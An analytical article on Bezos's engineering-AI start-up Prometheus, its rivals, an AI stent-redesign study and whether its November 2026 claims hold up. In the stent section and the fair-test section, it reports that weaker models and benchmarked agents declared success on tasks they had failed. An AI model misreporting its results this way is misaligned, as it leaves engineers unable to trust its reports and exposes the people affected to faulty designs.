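Programmers are the closest recent comparison, because AI became able to do much of their work first. In May, Bezos compared a programmer with AI to someone who has been digging out a basement with a shovel and is about to get a bulldozer. He said that writing code is only the execution, that the real job is to identify problems and help solve them, and that people will never run out of problems.

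Andrew Ross Sorkin pointed out that technology companies had been laying people off, and that Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, had directly blamed AI. Bezos replied that Amazon's layoffs were "not because of AI". When Sorkin began to ask about the cost of the transition, Bezos talked about building permits.

The best-known early evidence that AI may be reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to follow workers in jobs that AI can partly do. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Part of the fall may have other causes, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. But coding tools have improved greatly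 since July 2025, so later figures could be worse.

The same split between young and experienced workers could easily appear in mechanical engineering. Junior engineers often set up simulations, revise CAD models and check dimensions, which teaches them what a sensible design looks like. Prometheus is most likely to automate these tasks first. Even if the founders are right that the world will need more engineers overall, graduates could have fewer ways to become engineers.

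The effect will probably be slower in physical engineering than in software. A programmer can test new code in seconds and distribute it for almost nothing, while an engineer's design still has to be built in a workshop. This delay protects existing jobs for a while but also limits how quickly new products can create new ones.

In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of mechanical engineers would grow by 9% between 2024 and 2034, and the number of aerospace engineers by 6%. Such projections rely heavily on past trends, though, which would no longer hold if a tool cut the labour in a project to a hundredth, or even a tenth, of what it is now.

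### Regulating the tool or its use

Faber also asked the founders about an essay Amodei had published that day, which Faber described as calling for more government involvement in AI. Bezos said he was glad of the rules that keep bridges standing, aircraft safe and medicines from being toxic, and saw no reason why similar rules wouldn't eventually cover AI tools. But he said governments should regulate "the application level". He compared AI to knives, which he called important tools that shouldn't be outlawed even though somebody occasionally misuses one. In May he had warned against hamstringing AI by regulating it too early.

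This works well for the fuel valve. The regulator tests the engine that contains the valve, and doesn't need to know whether the valve's shape came from a person, a solver or a neural network. If Prometheus's software makes a mistake, the test has a good chance of catching it.

The argument is weaker if simulation replaces the test, because the regulator then has to trust the tool. In aviation software development, a company that uses a program to skip a check already has to qualify the program itself if nobody verifies its output. Prometheus would probably face a similar requirement if its customers wanted to certify an engine with fewer physical tests. It will be harder to avoid regulatory scrutiny of the tool if the founders want much faster approval.

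Misuse raises a separate difficulty. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that the most capable general-purpose models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the models can spread widely. A system that can design almost any machine might be able to design a missile part as readily as an aircraft valve, and someone building a missile in secret would not apply for certification. To prevent that kind of use, a government would have to control who gets the tool or which designs it will produce.

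## Rivals, software incumbents and general-purpose AI models

A government that wanted to control who gets an artificial engineer would have to deal with other suppliers besides Prometheus. Other start-ups are training neural networks on physics, and companies that sell CAD and simulation software are adding AI to their products. Engineers can also connect a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to the software they already have.

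| | What it models | Main source of data | What it sells | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Parts and machines, and how to make them | Its own simulations, some test results | No public product yet | Internal results |
| Accelerated Understanding | Physical fields in many industries | Simulators and physical equations | Design work with chipmakers | One very large test, plus earlier academic results |
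| Periodic Labs | New materials | Robot experiments | AI for industrial research | Its founders' earlier results |
| P-1 AI | Products assembled from many components | Invented designs | An AI engineer called Archie | Early work on cooling equipment |
| Neural Concept | The performance of shapes such as car bodies | Customers' own simulations | Surrogates and links to CAD software | Use by manufacturers |
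| Established software companies | Nearly all of engineering, mostly with solvers | Their own solvers | CAD, solvers and AI additions | Faster simulations |
| General-purpose models | Whatever their tools can compute | Text, code and solver feedback | Subscriptions and paid use | Published engineering tests |

### Accelerated Understanding

Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik, the two researchers who declined to lead Prometheus, now run what is probably its most direct competitor, Accelerated Understanding. Anandkumar is a Caltech professor who has also worked at Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, and Jenik is her husband. They started the company in early 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026), before they met Bajaj for dinner late that year. AsiaOne reported that his offer included a 35% stake in Prometheus.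 Even if later rounds had diluted it to 10%, that stake would have been worth about $4 billion on paper in June 2026.

On 25 August 2026 the couple unveiled an AI model for physics that had handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt. That is about 5 million times what the flagship models of Anthropic and Google can usually take in, according to Reuters. The comparison is loose, because a language model reads pieces of words and this model reads numbers, such as the temperature at one point. A block with 1,500 points along each side, recorded at 1,500 moments, contains about 5 trillion such numbers.

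Engineering simulations do get this big. *CANTO* checked its car shapes with OpenFOAM runs that had about 22 million cells and 133,333 time steps, so a complete record of one run would contain about 3 trillion values for each quantity. At four bytes each, 5 trillion values take up 20 terabytes, far more than any one AI chip can hold. According to Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, a machine-made summary of an interview with the founders, the company had to build software that splits a single example among many machines.

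The model uses neural operators, networks that turn one field into another. Anandkumar helped develop them and argues that transformers can't work at this scale. "All of the world's compute will not be enough," she said in Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*. But her argument applies only to the simplest kind of transformer, because designs like Transolver don't compare every point with every other.

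Like Prometheus, the company makes training data with simulators. It trains the model on simple equations and coarse grids first, then on harder equations and finer grids. It also checks the model's output against the physical equations, which gives a correction at every point instead of one score for the whole answer. Summify reports that a large model trained on several areas of physics did better than models of the same size trained on one area each. If that is right, it is encouraging for Prometheus's single multiphysics model, but Summify's summary gives no error figures.

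The 5-trillion-point test shows that the model can take in an enormous simulation, but not how accurate its output is. The best evidence of accuracy comes from Anandkumar's academic work, in which her groups built a separate model for each problem. One of them, FourCastNet, forecasts weather about as well as the best conventional simulations, according to Latent Space. Another, trained on a few thousand examples, predicts disruptions in a fusion reactor's plasma a million times faster than a traditional simulation.

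Her most relevant result for engineering is a design for a medical catheter. Bacteria can travel up a catheter against the flow, and her team wanted to stop them by placing triangular shapes inside the tube. The team tested different shapes in simulation and 3D printed only the best design. In a later experiment, it reduced bacterial contamination a hundredfold, she told Business Standard. Few surrogate studies include a physical test. But this catheter is much simpler than a fuel valve, and the result doesn't show how well the new general model works.

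Accelerated Understanding is targeting semiconductor and energy companies first. Anandkumar said it was already working with chipmakers, whom she would not name, on layouts that keep densely packed transistors from overheating. The company has not disclosed its backers either.

### Periodic Labs, P-1 AI and Neural Concept

Periodic Labs, the start-up with the robot laboratory, is less of a rival than early reports suggested. Its founders are Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led work on materials at Google DeepMind. In November 2026, 宇航猿 still put the company's funding at $300 million, from a 2025 seed round, and noted that Bezos had invested some of his own money.

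In 2023, Cubuk's team at DeepMind predicted hundreds of thousands of stable crystals, but some chemists doubted that many would be new or useful. Robots that make and measure the materials directly address that criticism. For the fuel valve, Periodic might find a rubber that shrinks less at −55 °C, while Prometheus would redesign the parts around the seal, so a valve maker could easily want both.

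P-1 AI has a goal much closer to Prometheus's but, as far as is publicly known, a tiny fraction of the money. It announced $23 million of seed funding in April 2025. Its co-founder Paul Eremenko was previously chief technology officer of Airbus. Its product, Archie, is an AI agent meant to join a company's engineering team and do a junior engineer's work, starting with cooling equipment. P-1 trains Archie on invented product designs whose performance the company can calculate, because no industry has produced enough real designs to learn from.

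Neural Concept, a Swiss spin-off from the technical university in Lausanne, already sells software that manufacturers use to train surrogates on their own past simulations. Training on in-house data is a sensible response to the failures on unfamiliar cars that Nerrise and colleagues found, because a surrogate trained on one company's brake ducts only has to work on that company's brake ducts. Neural Concept raised $100 million in December 2025 in a round led by Goldman Sachs, which invested in Prometheus six months later.

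In October 2026 Neural Concept launched a product that lets AI agents operate commercial engineering programs inside a customer's own systems, from CAD through meshing to the solver. Its *MCP Bridge* (2026) lists CATIA and Abaqus (Dassault Systèmes), NX and HyperMesh (Siemens), and ANSA (Cadence), all owned by large software companies. Prometheus is reportedly building its own CAD, simulation and agents as one system, whereas Neural Concept is betting that manufacturers will keep their current programs and let agents run them.

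### The companies that own the solvers

These software companies are also growing through acquisitions. Siemens bought Altair, the maker of HyperMesh, in March 2025 for about $10 billion. In July Synopsys, which sells chip design software, bought Ansys, the maker of the Fluent flow solver, for about $35 billion. The combined company can simulate a chip's circuits as well as its heat and mechanical stress, the kind of problem Bajaj described with the phone's radio module.

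Nvidia supplies AI to several of them. It released a family of open physics models called Apollo in November 2025, and Siemens is building Nvidia's AI physics technology into its flow solver, Simcenter STAR-CCM+, according to Nvidia's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics*. Engineers will be able to explore many designs with a surrogate model and use the conventional solver for detailed runs in the same program. Nvidia can afford to give models away because customers need chips to run them. Its researchers are also working on inverse design and on neural operators that can represent CAD geometry directly, according to Nvidia's *CFD and engineering design*. This work overlaps with much of what Prometheus is building.

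The largest measured gain that NVIDIA reports is Synopsys's speed-up of "up to 500x", which combines the effects of AI and of running the solver on GPUs. If the GPUs alone made a simulation 50 times faster, AI would account for only the remaining factor of ten. "Up to" also means that most simulations gain less. Under McGreivy and Hakim's rules, the figure means little without the accuracy and the solver used for comparison.

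Autodesk and Dassault have focused more on helping people with CAD. In September 2025 Autodesk announced "neural CAD", models that generate editable geometry from a written description or a sketch. Dassault has added AI assistants, which it calls virtual companions, to its design software. These tools compete more with the CAD part of Prometheus's plan than with its physics models.

All of these companies have an advantage over the start-ups because manufacturers already store their designs in the companies' file formats and trust their solvers. An engine maker can try a new AI feature in Fluent without moving files or asking its regulator to accept an unfamiliar solver. Even Bajaj doesn't expect Prometheus to eliminate CAD systems.

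But AI could also hurt the established software vendors. Grabowski (2026) argues in *CAD Heading into Stormy Waters* that AI might both reinvigorate and undermine the engineering software industry. Vendors typically charge for each user or for each simulation running at once. If ten engineers with AI agents can do the work of a hundred, a vendor loses most of its user licences. It might make up for this by selling many more simulations, since agents can start them at any hour.

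### A language model redesigns a stent

General-purpose models have improved quickly at this kind of work. In the strongest result so far, published in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a doctor expands inside the body with a balloon. As the stent opens, the metal strains most at the bends of its zigzag struts and can crack there. The task was to reduce that strain without narrowing the opened stent or adding metal.

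In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave the model about 1,650 adjustable CAD values and a budget of 15 simulations, including one of the original design. In each round, the model wrote up to three design files. Ordinary software turned each file into a solid shape and a mesh, and Abaqus simulated it in about two hours. The model then received the strain in each named bend and could also write programs to examine the full results before it proposed the next designs.

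The team gave Tosca, Dassault's industrial shape optimiser, the same number of simulations. Tosca moves the points on a part's surface a little at a time. The team ran it once from the original stent and once from a simple improvement that GPT-6 Astra had suggested. "Strain in the bends" below is the strain level that 90% of the bends stay under.

| Method | Change in strain in the bends | Change at the most strained spot |
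|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −32% | −32% |
| Tosca, from the original stent | −10% | +5% |
| Tosca, from GPT-6 Astra's first suggestion | −20% | −17% |

The model calls cost about $19. Three quarters of the improvement came in the first round, when the model had only the original stent's results to work from. The model thickened the tips of the bends and later lengthened the struts by a fifth. Tosca could not make changes like these because it refines a surface within the existing proportions.

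Starostina and colleagues tested whether the model was using the simulations or just recalling what good stents look like. Without telling the model, they swapped the strain results between bends and asked it to predict where the next designs would strain most. Of its 18 predictions, 14 fell among the five bends with the highest strain in the false results, and only one fell among the five with the highest real strain. So the model was using the results, though its first idea came mostly from its existing knowledge of the physics.

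The team also ran one of the model's earlier designs through a more detailed simulation that the model had never been given, which included squeezing the stent onto the balloon. The worst spot suffered 63% less damage than in the original. However, slightly more of the metal passed the point at which it starts to fail (8.6% against 7.0%), and the stent took about 16% more force to squeeze.

This comparison covers only one part, and GPT-6 Astra's lead would probably shrink against an expert who had time to tune Tosca. On a simpler problem with only four values to change, a good conventional search method was competitive. People also defined in advance which features of the stent could change. They set up the simulation beforehand too, because weaker models accepted incorrect set-ups and reported success.

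### Where general models still fail

Other tests from the autumn of 2026 had less favorable results. *CADWorld* (2026) tested seven agents on 200 tasks in the free program FreeCAD, which they operated through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The best agent completed 17.5% of the tasks, and a human expert completed 87%. This weakness may not matter for long, since products like Neural Concept's let an agent work without using the screen.

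Agents do much worse when they have to choose suitable software themselves. In the test by Gao and colleagues, they scored only 30% of what they got when the task named the program. All seven models scored zero on 129 of the 306 tasks. GPT-6 Astra is newer than all seven, so the figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

Mechanisms with moving parts add another difficulty, because a fuel valve, for example, can look right and still jam. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) gave agents vague requests for 46 families of mechanism and used simulation to check whether the designs worked. Models that were good at producing 3D shapes were not necessarily good at designing working mechanisms.

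Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, scored 48.3 out of 100 on tasks done by typed commands, practically the same as Claude Opus 5's 48.6. Across the whole test, DeepSeek cost $0.80 a task and Claude cost $18.78, which should worry anyone who plans to charge a lot for an AI engineer. A manufacturer can also run an open model on its own machines, so a valve maker that refuses to send its designs to Prometheus could still have a passable agent.

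### Whether Prometheus has a lasting advantage

In June David Faber asked Bezos why one of the big language models wouldn't eventually do what Prometheus is trying to do. Bezos replied that those models learned from what was already on the internet, while Prometheus has to create its data or obtain data that is very hard to access. When Faber asked whether this was a moat, Bezos said it was "very differentiated", according to CNBC. The same day he told Hoffman that moats were the last thing he was worried about.

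The stent result complicates the argument about data, because GPT-6 Astra needed only about 30 hours of ordinary simulation and no specially collected physics data. Running 1,000 simulations to train a surrogate would take as much solver time as 67 such redesigns, before the surrogate could make any predictions. Prometheus's method makes more sense when a team wants to search thousands of designs, or when many customers share one model, but for a single part a language model with a good solver may already be enough.

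Simulated data is also hard to keep exclusive. Accelerated Understanding generates its own in much the same way. *How an AI Agent Cracked an Industry Benchmark*, from PhysicsX, another start-up in this field, suggests that simulated examples can also reveal the rules that produced them. The benchmark supplies 500 solved examples of a flat piece of material under tension, and entrants normally train a network on them. PhysicsX instead had an AI agent work out how the original solver must have produced the examples and write a new simulator, which matched the stress in one example to within 0.00001%. Prometheus's simulations are presumably far more complicated than that.

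The remaining barrier is the cost of doing all this on a large scale. It would seriously hinder P-1 AI but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which have more computing power than Prometheus and could generate physics data themselves if they thought the market was worth it. Bajaj's answer in November was that specialists win even among language models, and he cited Anthropic's lead in coding, 宇航猿 reported. The example is odd because Anthropic gained that lead by training a general model to be especially good at code, and it could try the same with engineering.

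Prometheus may have a better advantage in owning its simulation software. In the stent study, the simulations mostly ran one after another because the team shared its software licences with colleagues and rarely had enough free to run two at once. Anyone who wants an agent to run thousands of simulations on a commercial solver has to pay for them, and the vendor can raise the price or favour its own AI. Prometheus developed its own multiphysics simulation system, according to 宇航猿, so no software vendor can limit how many simulations it runs.

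That could also lead general models to use Prometheus's products instead of competing with them. An agent like GPT-6 Astra can call any tool that accepts text commands, which could include a fast, accurate simulator from Prometheus. Prometheus would then sell the simulator while another company sold the agent that does the engineering. That would be a reasonable business, but much smaller than the one Bezos has described.

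Real test results would be the hardest thing for any of these companies to copy. A language model can't get them by running a solver, nor can Accelerated Understanding derive them from equations. Prometheus has some from its unnamed partners. Manufacturers hold most of the rest, and many of them already keep their designs in Siemens or Dassault software. They can train a private surrogate with Neural Concept's tools and share nothing, which is roughly what Bezos advised companies with unique data to do.

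## The results claimed in November 2026

Manufacturers comparing these suppliers had almost no figures from Prometheus until late 2026. In June, Bezos told CNBC only that some simulations ran much faster than with older techniques. He was more specific on 17 November, when he and Bajaj spoke for 32 minutes at Semafor's conference in Menlo Park, California.

Bezos's main claim was about analog chips, radios and valves. According to 宇航猿, he said that a team of 10 to 20 engineers used to need six to nine months to design one of these, and that Prometheus's system can do it in 12 hours. Tiarsmith reported that the tools had already "designed" analog chips and radios in that time. Faisal (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO*, wrote instead that the system can complete "simulations" for such designs in 12 hours.

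The last version would be a much smaller achievement, because someone would still have to produce the designs. Faisal's article came out two days after 宇航猿's and repeats many of its details, including the warm glow on the company's home page, so it is probably a loose retelling, and Bezos most likely meant whole designs.

A design that takes ten engineers six months requires 60 engineer-months, and one that takes twenty engineers nine months requires 180. At an assumed $20,000 a month per engineer, including office and software, the labour would cost between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. Cutting the time to 12 hours is a 365-fold speed-up from six months and a nearly 550-fold speed-up from nine. In June Bezos had promised Axios a tenfold improvement, but that covered the whole process from idea to manufactured product, most of which comes after the design.

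### What the 12 hours included

An analog chip handles signals that vary continuously, such as the voltage from a microphone. Software has long done most of the layout of digital chips, which work with ones and zeros, but engineers still do much of the analog work by hand because noise, heat and tiny differences between transistors can spoil the result. Automating that work could therefore bring a large saving.

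How impressive the claim is depends on the specification, which Bezos is not reported to have given. A simple amplifier may have a dozen transistors, and for years researchers have had programs that choose their sizes automatically. A chip that manages all the power in a phone has far more parts, and they interfere with one another. Valves range from a catalogue water valve, whose diameter an engineer could change in an afternoon, to the aircraft fuel valve described earlier, which has to meet half a dozen conflicting requirements.

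The system can't have built and tested these products in 12 hours. A chip factory normally needs a couple of months or more to make a new design, and opening the fuel valve 50,000 times takes nearly six days. Bezos must therefore have been describing designs on a computer. It is less clear whether the engineers' six to nine months include building and testing. If a nine-month valve project includes five months of prototypes and tests, the fair comparison is between 12 hours and four months. That would still be an enormous improvement, but the new design would also need the five months of prototypes and tests.

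Prometheus may have built some of the designs later, but no account of the talk mentions measurements of a physical part. 宇航猿 points out that an engineering mistake can be more serious than a chatbot's mistake in a few lines of code, because it could burst a valve under pressure or ruin a whole batch of chips.

Even if only one run in ten gave a usable design, ten runs in a row would take five days, which is still far quicker than six months. The difficulty is telling the good design from the nine bad ones. If the system uses its own simulation to choose, it may pick the design whose performance the simulation most overestimates, for the reason given earlier about optimisers and surrogates.

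Human help could change the result more. An engineer might spend weeks turning a customer's wishes into a precise specification, choosing which materials the system may use, and checking what comes out. The table compares the 60 to 180 engineer-months with different amounts of such work:

| Engineers' time spent preparing and checking | Reduction in labour |
|---|---|
| One working day | 1,200 to 3,600 times |
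| 1 engineer-month | 60 to 180 times |
| 10 engineer-months | 6 to 18 times |
| 30 engineer-months | 2 to 6 times |

All four rows are consistent with a system that runs for 12 hours. A customer would probably be happy with any of them, but only the first two would fit the hundredfold saving Bezos described to Hoffman in June.

The computing cost is also unknown, though it is unlikely to undermine the claim. At the rental price of $4 per chip per hour assumed earlier, 12 hours on one AI chip cost $48. The system would have to use 25,000 chips to cost as much as the cheaper team of engineers, and 75,000 to cost as much as the more expensive one. If nine runs failed for every success, the thresholds would fall to 2,500 and 7,500 chips, which is still a lot of computing for one valve. These figures exclude the cost of training the models, which the company has to recover across all its customers.

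The claim is broadly plausible. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used neural networks to design radio-frequency circuits in a fraction of the usual time. GPT-6 Astra improved a stent with about 30 hours of simulation. Both tasks were narrower than designing a complete radio or valve. Both research teams also published their methods, so other engineers could look for mistakes.

### The Mars helicopter

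Bezos and Bajaj's other example was a Mars helicopter. A Prometheus engineer who had worked on the one built by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory asked the system, in a single prompt, to redesign it. The system compared a four-rotor craft, a fixed-wing aircraft and a coaxial helicopter, which has two rotors turning in opposite directions on the same axis. According to 宇航猿, it chose the coaxial layout and produced a design very similar to NASA's. It also drew up requirements and calculated details such as the chord of the blades (their width from front to back).

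NASA's helicopter, Ingenuity, weighed 1.8 kg and had coaxial rotors about 1.2 metres across. It first flew in April 2021 and made 72 flights. NASA's engineers published its layout, dimensions and much of the analysis behind them, and thousands of news stories and encyclopedia pages repeated the basics. Any model trained on a large share of the internet has almost certainly been trained on descriptions of this design.

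A system that could only recall the answer would be very likely to choose the coaxial layout. A system that could really design aircraft might choose it slightly less often, because it could find a good alternative. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first would choose it 95% of the time and the second 80%. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before the test should then put the chance of real design ability at about 46%. Whatever the true figures, the choice isn't strong evidence of design ability unless a system relying on recall would have been less likely to make it.

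Even without recalling Ingenuity, a student could eliminate one of the three options with a short calculation. A wing's lift is proportional to the density of the air, the wing's area and the square of the speed. Mars has roughly a sixtieth of the Earth's air density and 0.38 of its gravity, so the same aeroplane has to fly faster by a factor of

√(0.38 × 60) ≈ 4.8

A model aeroplane that lands at 10 metres a second on Earth would have to land at about 48 metres a second (170 kilometres an hour) on Mars, among rocks and without a runway. That leaves the two kinds of rotorcraft. Four rotors on arms are harder to fold away beneath a rover, where Ingenuity travelled, so the coaxial layout is a reasonable choice if the prompt mentioned that limit.

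The engineer knew how NASA had solved the problem. If the system asked about anything unclear in the prompt, the engineer's answers about how the craft must fold or how much it must carry could have unintentionally steered it towards Ingenuity. Any answers would also have given the system more help than "one prompt" suggests.

The test still has some value because it suggests that the system can turn a short request into numerical requirements, consider several layouts and carry one of them through to the size of a blade. The general agents that Gao and colleagues tested often failed when a design had to pass through several programs. The blade could be the most informative part of the result. If its chord matched NASA's, the system might have recalled it. But if the chord differed and a trusted solver showed that the new blade flew as well as NASA's, the blade would be much better evidence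 of design ability than the familiar layout.

The engineer could have made the test better by inventing a planet with half the Earth's gravity and a twentieth of its air density, then asking for a craft that carries 3 kg and folds into a box of a given size. No document would contain the answer, and an aerodynamicist could check it. The engineer could also have varied the air density and watched whether the blades changed in the right direction. Starostina and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-6 Astra false strain results for the stent and found that its predictions followed them.

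### Blue Origin's two projects

The tests at Blue Origin are potentially more useful because a rocket company has to use what it designs. Faisal and 宇航猿 reported that Blue Origin had privately tested the tools on two projects. Neither named the projects or gave a result, so the tests could range from a few engineers trying the software on a bracket to using it to design a part that will fly on New Glenn.

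Two successes would also be weak evidence of reliability. A tool that fails in 30% of projects has a 49% chance of succeeding in two out of two. Manufacturers would want a much longer record, including the projects in which engineers abandoned the tool for their old software.

Blue Origin has nearly everything needed for a serious trial of Prometheus's tools: engineers who didn't build them, workshops, test stands, and records of how long earlier parts took to develop. But Prometheus would have to keep the parts used in the trial out of its training data. 宇航猿 called Blue Origin Bezos's "training ground". Using Blue Origin's projects that way is fine for improving the tools, but it could make the same projects unreliable as a test of them.

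### A fair test

A fair test would use specifications that Prometheus had not seen. An outside group could write twelve of them, four each for analog chips, radios and valves, after the company had committed to one version of its system. Without telling the company, the group could add a thirteenth with contradictory requirements. A good engineer would report the contradiction, but the agents in Gao and colleagues' test usually declared success when they had failed.

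An experienced team would work from the same specifications, with its usual software. Both sides would record every hour of human work, and Prometheus would also record its computing costs. Each side's first submitted design would count, along with any failed runs before it. Otherwise Prometheus could run the system a hundred times and show only the best result.

The organisers would then have the same workshops and chip factories make several copies of each design. They would give the finished parts random labels before sending them to a test laboratory, so that the staff couldn't favour either side. Some designs might be recognisable from their odd shapes, which is a reason to rely on measurements rather than opinions about which design looks better. For a valve, the laboratory would measure leakage, pressure loss and closing time at both ends of the temperature range, then open and close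 it 50,000 times. The workshops' prices and reject rates would show whether the designs were practical to make.

If Bezos's figures are right, twelve human designs would take 720 to 2,160 engineer-months and cost roughly $14 million to $43 million in labour. That is at most 0.3% of the money Prometheus has reportedly raised. The company could spend less by using finished projects from manufacturers that have never published the designs. They already know how long their engineers took and how the parts performed, so only the new designs would need to be made and tested.

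Twelve designs would be plenty to establish a speed-up of several hundred times, but they would be weaker evidence of quality. Even if all twelve of Prometheus's designs passed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 22%, because at that rate twelve designs in a row would pass about one time in twenty. An aerospace customer would need far more evidence, and would still have to satisfy its regulator.

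In the meantime, Prometheus could publish something much smaller, such as the specification for one valve alongside its measured results. If the system really designs a valve in 12 hours, a machine shop could cut the housing from solid metal within weeks. Prometheus may already have shared such results privately with customers. A company that isn't yet selling anything has little reason to give competitors these details, so its silence is only weak evidence that the results are poor.

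### Whether one system can be a general engineer

According to 宇航猿, an anonymous early core researcher at Prometheus raised a more basic doubt, telling the media that the breadth of engineering was hopeless and that there was no such thing as "one general engineer". 宇航猿 did not name the outlet or give a date. The researcher may have been talking about an early version of the plan, and it is unclear whether that person still works there.

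The objection is reasonable, whoever made it. People who design valves spend years learning the habits of their field and usually can't design radio chips. 宇航猿 adds that making one underlying model work across mechanics, heat, electromagnetism and chemical engineering is far harder than building a language model. The surrogates that Nerrise and colleagues tested did not transfer well from one collection of cars to another, which is a much smaller step than working across those fields.

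But Prometheus could build a useful product without proving the researcher wrong. In June Bajaj described the artificial general engineer as a set of tools. A customer who asks for a valve wouldn't care whether one large network designed it or an agent passed the job to a specialised valve model. Using specialised models would make expansion more expensive, because the company would need new data and new engineers for each field. Investors who hope for a trillion-dollar company are relying on new fields becoming cheaper to enter as the system learns more.

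Chips, radios, valves and a helicopter are a fairly broad set of examples. Analog chips and radios have a lot in common, but a valve depends on moving fluid and sealing surfaces, and a helicopter on aerodynamics. If the same system designed all four without special preparation, that would be good evidence that the system is general. The accounts of the talk don't establish that it did, and Prometheus chose the examples. In a fair test, the outside group could therefore add a few products the company had never mentioned, perhaps a gearbox and a heat exchanger, and give the company no time to prepare.

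### The company at the end of 2026

Prometheus grew from the roughly 150 employees Axios reported in June to about 250 in November. 宇航猿 reported that the team includes people from Microsoft and from the Epic Games division that makes its game engine, the software that draws and runs a game's three-dimensional world. Their experience with fast three-dimensional graphics would be useful for CAD.

The company's advisers include Chase Johnson, a former lawyer at the defence technology company Anduril, and the US Army scientist mentioned earlier. 宇航猿 took this as a clear sign that Prometheus wants to enter the defence industry. Two advisers are weak evidence for that, since a company that designs jet engines and works with a rocket maker would need advice about military customers and export rules anyway. However, defence was also among the reported targets of the fund for buying manufacturers.

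If Prometheus sets up a workshop in the West Oakland building it leased in August, its engineers could make and measure one of the 12-hour valves there. They would still have to send analog chips to an outside factory.

Prometheus still had no public product in late November, and Faisal noted that it had announced no customers and no date for opening its tools to others. Manufacturers therefore can't run the simplest check, which would be to try the system on one of their own parts.

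According to a report by The Next Web that Tiarsmith cites, Bezos was asked at the conference whether he would follow Elon Musk, who is merging his own companies, and combine Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin. Bezos called it a funny idea, then said, "I don't see that right now. I have nothing to announce."

The phrase "right now" is weak evidence that Bezos has considered a merger. He is executive chairman of Amazon, a listed company, so he could hardly have discussed a possible merger on stage, and he might have given the same answer either way. Prometheus would gain a lot of computing power from joining Amazon, whose capital spending for 2026 Tiarsmith puts at roughly $220 billion. At that rate, Amazon spends as much in about 24 days as the $14.5 billion Prometheus has raised. But Amazon's shareholders would have to pay for a company without a product, and Bezos would be on both sides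 of the negotiation over its price.
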